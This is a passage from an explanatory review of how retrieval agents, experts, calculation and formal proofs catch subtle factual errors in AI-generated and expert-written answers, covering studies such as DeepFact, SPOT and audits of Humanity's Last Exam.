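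The same problem arises when a model looks for faulty reasoning. In preliminary tests by Glockner and colleagues, language models reported fallacies in 85 to 99 per cent of the false claims, but also in 78 to 99 per cent of the true ones. The researchers asked which fallacies applied, not whether there were any, which probably encouraged false alarms.

When a claim stretches a study's findings, a wider search helps only if someone has already done the research that refutes the claim. Large trials later found that hydroxychloroquine did not help patients in hospital with COVID-19, so a checker that looked beyond the cited study would now find strong evidence against the claim. In early 2020, before those trials, a checker would have found little more than laboratory results, and would have had to notice for itself that they came from cells rather than patients.

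## Errors caught by experts, full-text search and calculation

The best evidence that retrieval-based checking can catch subtle errors comes from *DeepFact*, which tested a search agent, a model that plans its own searches and reads whole documents. The agent judged claims from long research reports with 83.4 per cent accuracy, while SAFE, which uses only search snippets, reached 55.9 per cent on the same claims. Experts who reviewed evidence from such agents also caught far more errors than they had alone.

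### How the search agent works

The claims came from deep research reports, which are long surveys with citations that a model writes after many web searches. The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports on control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The agent checks each sentence whole, in five steps:

1. It reads the full report to work out what the sentence means in context.
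2. It writes up to five search queries on different aspects of the claim.
3. It fetches documents through Google, and a smaller model summarises each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document, to extract details that the summary left out.
5. It returns a verdict with its reasons, or searches once more if the evidence is still too thin.

The agent differs from a snippet-based checker mainly in its follow-up questions. A summary of the 2024 guideline would probably omit a footnote about atrial high-rate episodes, but a question about the minimum rate could retrieve the figure of 170. The researchers credit these questions for much of the agent's success, although they report no test of the agent without the questions.

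Using GPT-4.1, the agent processed about half a million tokens to check each sentence, which cost $1.16. At that rate, checking a 30-sentence answer would cost about $35. Checking five related sentences together reduced the cost to $0.30 per sentence, but accuracy fell to 77.9 per cent.

### Where the lead over SAFE comes from

The agent probably caught slightly fewer errors than SAFE, despite its lead of 27.5 percentage points. The published precision and recall measure how well each checker recognised *supported* claims. Together with the accuracy, they imply that about 61 per cent of the test claims were supported, which makes it possible to calculate how well each checker caught the unsupported ones.

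Out of every 1,000 claims, about 613 would be supported and 387 unsupported. SAFE would flag about 310 of the unsupported claims, but also 364 of the supported ones. The agent would flag about 297 unsupported claims and only 72 supported ones. The table gives the same estimates for other checkers, all using GPT-4.1 except in the last row. GPT-Researcher is an open research agent that the researchers adapted for checking.

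| Checker | Accuracy | Recall (estimated) | Precision (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| SAFE | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| GPT-Researcher | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| DeepFact's agent | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DeepFact's agent with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Working through whole documents therefore helped mainly by confirming true claims that SAFE had rejected for lack of evidence. SAFE also rejected too much partly because the scoring rejected a sentence if any one of its atomic claims failed. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error and accepted nearly everything that had a source on the right topic.

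The agent's precision would be lower on text with fewer errors. If only 5 per cent of the claims were wrong, as in the cardiology answers, and recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in four of the agent's flags would be right, compared with about one in fifteen of SAFE's.

"Unsupported" is also broader than "false", because it includes claims for which the evidence is inconclusive. About half of the unsupported claims were sentences the researchers had deliberately altered. The rest were the reports' own mistakes, and some of these were subtle. One report on language learning gave a correlation of 0.798 between positive emotions and engagement. The figure was real, but the study had measured positive and negative emotions together.

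### Labels that the agent helped to write

DeepFact's own agent had an advantage over the other checkers because it had influenced the labels that served as correct answers. Experts first labelled the claims alone, then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three agents in turn. The last two were DeepFact's agent running on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. When the experts found an agent's reasons stronger than their own, they changed the label. SAFE and VeriScore had no such influence on the labels. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of revision can shift labels towards the way an agent searches and reasons.

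They also tried the agent on three older collections whose labels it had not influenced. It disagreed with the labels on 15 per cent of the scientific claims in SciFact, 18 per cent of the claims in Factcheck-Bench and 45 per cent of those in ExpertQA.

Many of those labels seem to have been wrong. SciFact treated it as true that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label had found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. The agent rejected the claim because a known rare variant raises the risk, and an expert agreed. The label had left out the restriction to common variants, which is the kind of error that checking is supposed to miss.

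The researchers attributed 12 of the 29 disagreements on SciFact to labels that the supplied evidence did not support. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, and sided with the agent in 4 of those 10. On ExpertQA, experts who saw neither verdict sided with the agent in 28 of 30 sampled cases.

The researchers estimate from these reviews that the agent's true accuracy on SciFact was 94.7 per cent. That is probably too high, because they re-examined only the claims on which the agent and the label disagreed. They would have missed any claim where both gave the same wrong answer, so the review could only raise the score.

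### Experts with and without the agents' evidence

To measure the experts' own accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the test sentences. They had altered 120 of these to make them false and confirmed that the other 23 were supported. One alteration swapped the author names between two studies on antibiotic resistance. Another changed "among the factors" to "the primary factor" in a sentence about how persistence affects listening skills.

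The experts were doctoral students who had published in the field they were checking. They had written the research questions and chosen the reports they felt most confident about, and they knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Each chose three reports and there were 15 in total, which implies that there were only five experts. Working alone, they judged 60.8 per cent of the known-answer claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 80.4, 85.3 and 90.9 per cent as they reviewed evidence from the three agents.

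Because 120 of the 143 claims were false, an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84 per cent, and one who accepted everything 16 per cent. The experts' 60.8 per cent should be compared with these scores rather than with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. They gave 87 correct verdicts. If they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53 per cent. If they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87, or 73 per cent. Specialists in the field therefore missed between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors. After the last review, they had caught at least 107 of the 120, or 89 per cent.

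The published percentages for the first review can be turned back into numbers of claims, which show what the agent's evidence changed.

| Before the review | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent alone was right about 104 of the claims, or 73 per cent, so the expert and the agent together did better than either separately. The experts accepted most of the good corrections and resisted most of the bad ones. In the cardiology study, by contrast, the second model upheld nearly half of the objections the researchers classed as mistaken.

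The experts corrected none of the 16 shared mistakes, probably because they reviewed only claims on which the agent disagreed with them. A later agent could find those errors only by turning up evidence that the first had missed.

Some of the improvement may have come from a second look rather than from the agents. No group of experts reviewed its own verdicts without new evidence, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The check was also far from routine, since building the whole collection, including 323 further claims from computer science, took more than 400 hours of expert time.

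### What experts notice in answers about their own papers

The person who wrote a paper should be the best placed to spot an error about it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*) had scientists and engineers question a chatbot about papers they had written. The chatbot retrieved up to 60 sentences from the papers and answered with Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model from 2023.

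One question was about "BVI noise", which in the paper means blade vortex interaction noise, the sound produced when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The chatbot expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong type of sound source, a monopole instead of a dipole. Its explanation was consistent with its own mistake and might have convinced a reader from another field. The wording alone was enough to reveal the wrong expansion, because "Boundary Value Problem" does not match the letters BVI, but it gave no sign that the sound source was wrong.

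Other errors left no such trace. An answer about how a team had tested its microphones correctly listed four measurements but omitted the frequency, sound level and equipment needed to interpret the results. Another answer put the differences between a simulation and an experiment at up to 16 per cent, but the paper gave a range of 1 to 14 per cent.

After collecting such errors in 68 answers, the researchers turned them into a checklist and tried it with ten other experts. Each expert wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They thought aloud as they first read the answers, and then applied the checklist. The table shows how many of the ten reported each kind of error.

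| Kind of error | Commenting freely | Additional reports with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right concept, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten experts noticed on first reading that the chatbot had misunderstood something. Only one noticed an invented citation detail, by chance, because the mistake was in the expert's own name. Using the checklist, eight experts then found such errors, although the text of the paper names only five of them.

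As in *DeepFact*, the experts caught more errors when something directed their attention to a particular detail. The counts do not show what share of the errors they caught, because nobody compiled a full list. The chatbot also made cruder mistakes than a current model would. Experts checking a current model would have fewer crude mistakes to distract them, but the remaining subtle ones might be harder to see.

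### Web access without training in the field

In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested how well people can answer technical questions outside their field when they can search the web. They had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for a test called *GPQA*. Other specialists in the same fields answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

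At the time this was a good argument that looking things up cannot replace expertise. The strongest setup based on GPT-4 scored only 39 per cent. By the end of 2025, however, leading models had passed 90 per cent on Diamond, the most carefully vetted part of the test. A current model may therefore have enough knowledge to use a passage that a lay reader could not interpret. But the test measures question answering, and a model that can choose the right option may still miss a false statement in the middle of a paragraph, as the results on Scientist QA suggest.

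### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

Full-text search has also exposed errors in answers that human reviewers had approved. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on many subjects, with answers written by people. In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to check the text-only questions on chemistry and biology. It found published evidence against 29 per cent of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

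A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that experts dispute 15.4 per cent of the exam's answers overall and about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. Most of the gap between this 18 per cent and the earlier 29 per cent seems to come from the rule for counting a dispute. If one dissenting expert is enough, the paper's figure for these subjects rises to 25 per cent. The remaining four points could be due to chance or to the different mix of questions, since only the paper's sample included health. The two estimates also measure slightly different things, because an expert can dispute an answer that no publication contradicts. A publication that contradicts an answer can also be wrong.

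The selection process helps explain why so many errors survived. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. Several leading models also had to get a question wrong before it could enter the exam, and a question with a wrong answer key passes this filter easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 submissions, the 50 with a wrong key would pass the filter (unless a model happened to make the same mistake), along with 190 of the 950 sound ones. Questions with wrong keys would then make up 21 per cent of the exam.

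A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered every subject. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then tried to solve each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

Nearly three-quarters of the questions did not pass unchanged, but not all of their answers were wrong. Some corrections affected only the worked solution or the notation, and a question could lose its approval just for being ambiguous. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, the experts judged 38 per cent of the answers in biology and medicine to be wrong, and 37 per cent in mathematics. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not reach a verdict on most of the answers.

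Correcting the questions and answers improved the models' scores. On the corrected text-only questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2's from 8 to 47 per cent. Many of the answers that the old key had marked wrong were apparently correct.

However, the new key may favour the models somewhat, because models helped find the faulty questions and suggested some corrections. Before the revision, all seven models in the published results did much worse on these questions than on the whole exam, but afterwards all seven did better on them than on the whole exam. The corrected questions may be clearer and easier than the others, but the experts may also have preferred answers that several models agreed on.

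These audits weaken the claim that retrieval-based checking misses subtle errors, because they show that documents can expose errors in highly specialised answers. But the errors were in short answers written by people, and a checker can tell from an exam question which detail to examine. FutureHouse's figure also comes from people and software working together, so it does not measure an automatic checker's recall.

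### Errors in published papers

Finding an error is much harder when it could be anywhere in a long text. *SPOT* (2025), by Son and colleagues, tested models on 83 published papers from ten fields, containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of them, with a precision of 6.1 per cent. The other models found almost none. When the researchers ran a model eight times, it rarely found the same error again.

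A flag counted as wrong unless it matched a known error. Some of the unmatched flags may have pointed to mistakes that nobody had recorded, so the precision may be understated, but this does not explain the low recall.

Later results are better, though the test was easier. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as faulty formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83 per cent. Most were minor. The experts judged each reported mistake on its merits instead of comparing it with a list of known mistakes, and the papers came from one field, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement over *SPOT* is due to the newer model. The precision figure also doesn't measure how many mistakes the model missed.

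A search agent can look for conflicts between papers as well as within them. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) had FutureHouse's agent, PaperQA2, compare claims from 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature. It reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts confirmed 70 per cent of those they reviewed. Someone still has to work out which of the conflicting papers is wrong.

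### Checks that need neither wording nor retrieval

A program can check some statements without an outside source because they contain all the information needed. If an answer gives a company's revenue growth as 20 per cent, from 50 million to 51 million, a simple calculation shows that the growth was 2 per cent. BERTScore, by contrast, barely distinguishes "2%" from "20%".

The same method would catch a version of the running example. Suppose an answer gives the threshold as "175 beats per minute, or one beat every 353 milliseconds". A minute has 60,000 milliseconds, and 60,000 / 175 is 343, so the two figures cannot both be right. However, the calculation does not show which one is wrong, and it finds nothing if the answer gives only the 175, or gives 175 with 343. The threshold of 170 was chosen for the guideline, so no calculation can produce it.

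One of the altered claims in *DeepFact* has this weakness. The original sentence put the number of resistance genes in soil at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered one put it at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, or one in every 300 cells. Since 0.3 per cent is one in 333, the altered figures roughly agree, and a reader can tell they are too high only by checking the source.

Physics offers stronger checks because its quantities are tied together by laws. Zhai and colleagues describe an exam question about an exciton, a bound pair of charges in a semiconductor. The original solution had confused several energies and arrived at a negative value for one that has to be positive, which a program could have flagged as impossible. In a two-dimensional material, the energy that binds the pair at level *n* is

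E(*n*) = R / (*n* − ½)²

where R is a constant of the material. If the energy at the first level is 2 electronvolts, then R = 2 × ¼ = 0.5, and the energy at the third level is 0.5 / 6.25 = 0.08 electronvolts. This matches the corrected solution.

The calculation gives the right answer only if the checker uses the right formula. In a three-dimensional material, the energy is R / *n*², so the same starting value gives 2 / 9, or about 0.22 electronvolts. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, so to choose between them, a checker has to recognize from the question that the material is two-dimensional and know which formula applies. A model can get either of these wrong.

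Running a program is another direct test. If an answer uses a function with an invented option, the program stops with an error message, and nobody has to look the function up. This is more decisive than reading the code, as HalluHard's judge does. But a program can run without errors and still be wrong. One that counts atrial high-rate episodes from 175 beats per minute instead of 170 would pass every test in which no episode falls between those two rates. A test writer who believes the wrong threshold won't think to include such an episode.

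Sometimes running the code could even support the wrong answer. Another question that Zhai and colleagues corrected is about speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The chance of acceptance is

min(1, P / Q)

where P is the probability that the checking model gives to the word and Q is the probability that the drafting model gave to it. If both are the same model, P equals Q and the chance is exactly 1. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. An experiment on real hardware might well have produced a figure just below 1. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer because they read the question as being about the method and not about the machine.

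Formal proofs allow the strictest checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A swapped sign or a missing condition makes the check fail, however convincing the surrounding text is. If the check succeeds, the statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author's reasoning.

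The reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the answer, because a human or machine translator can drop a condition, just as a splitter can. The reader also has to check the definitions, because Lean would accept a valid proof about atrial high-rate episodes whether their definition started at 170 or 175.
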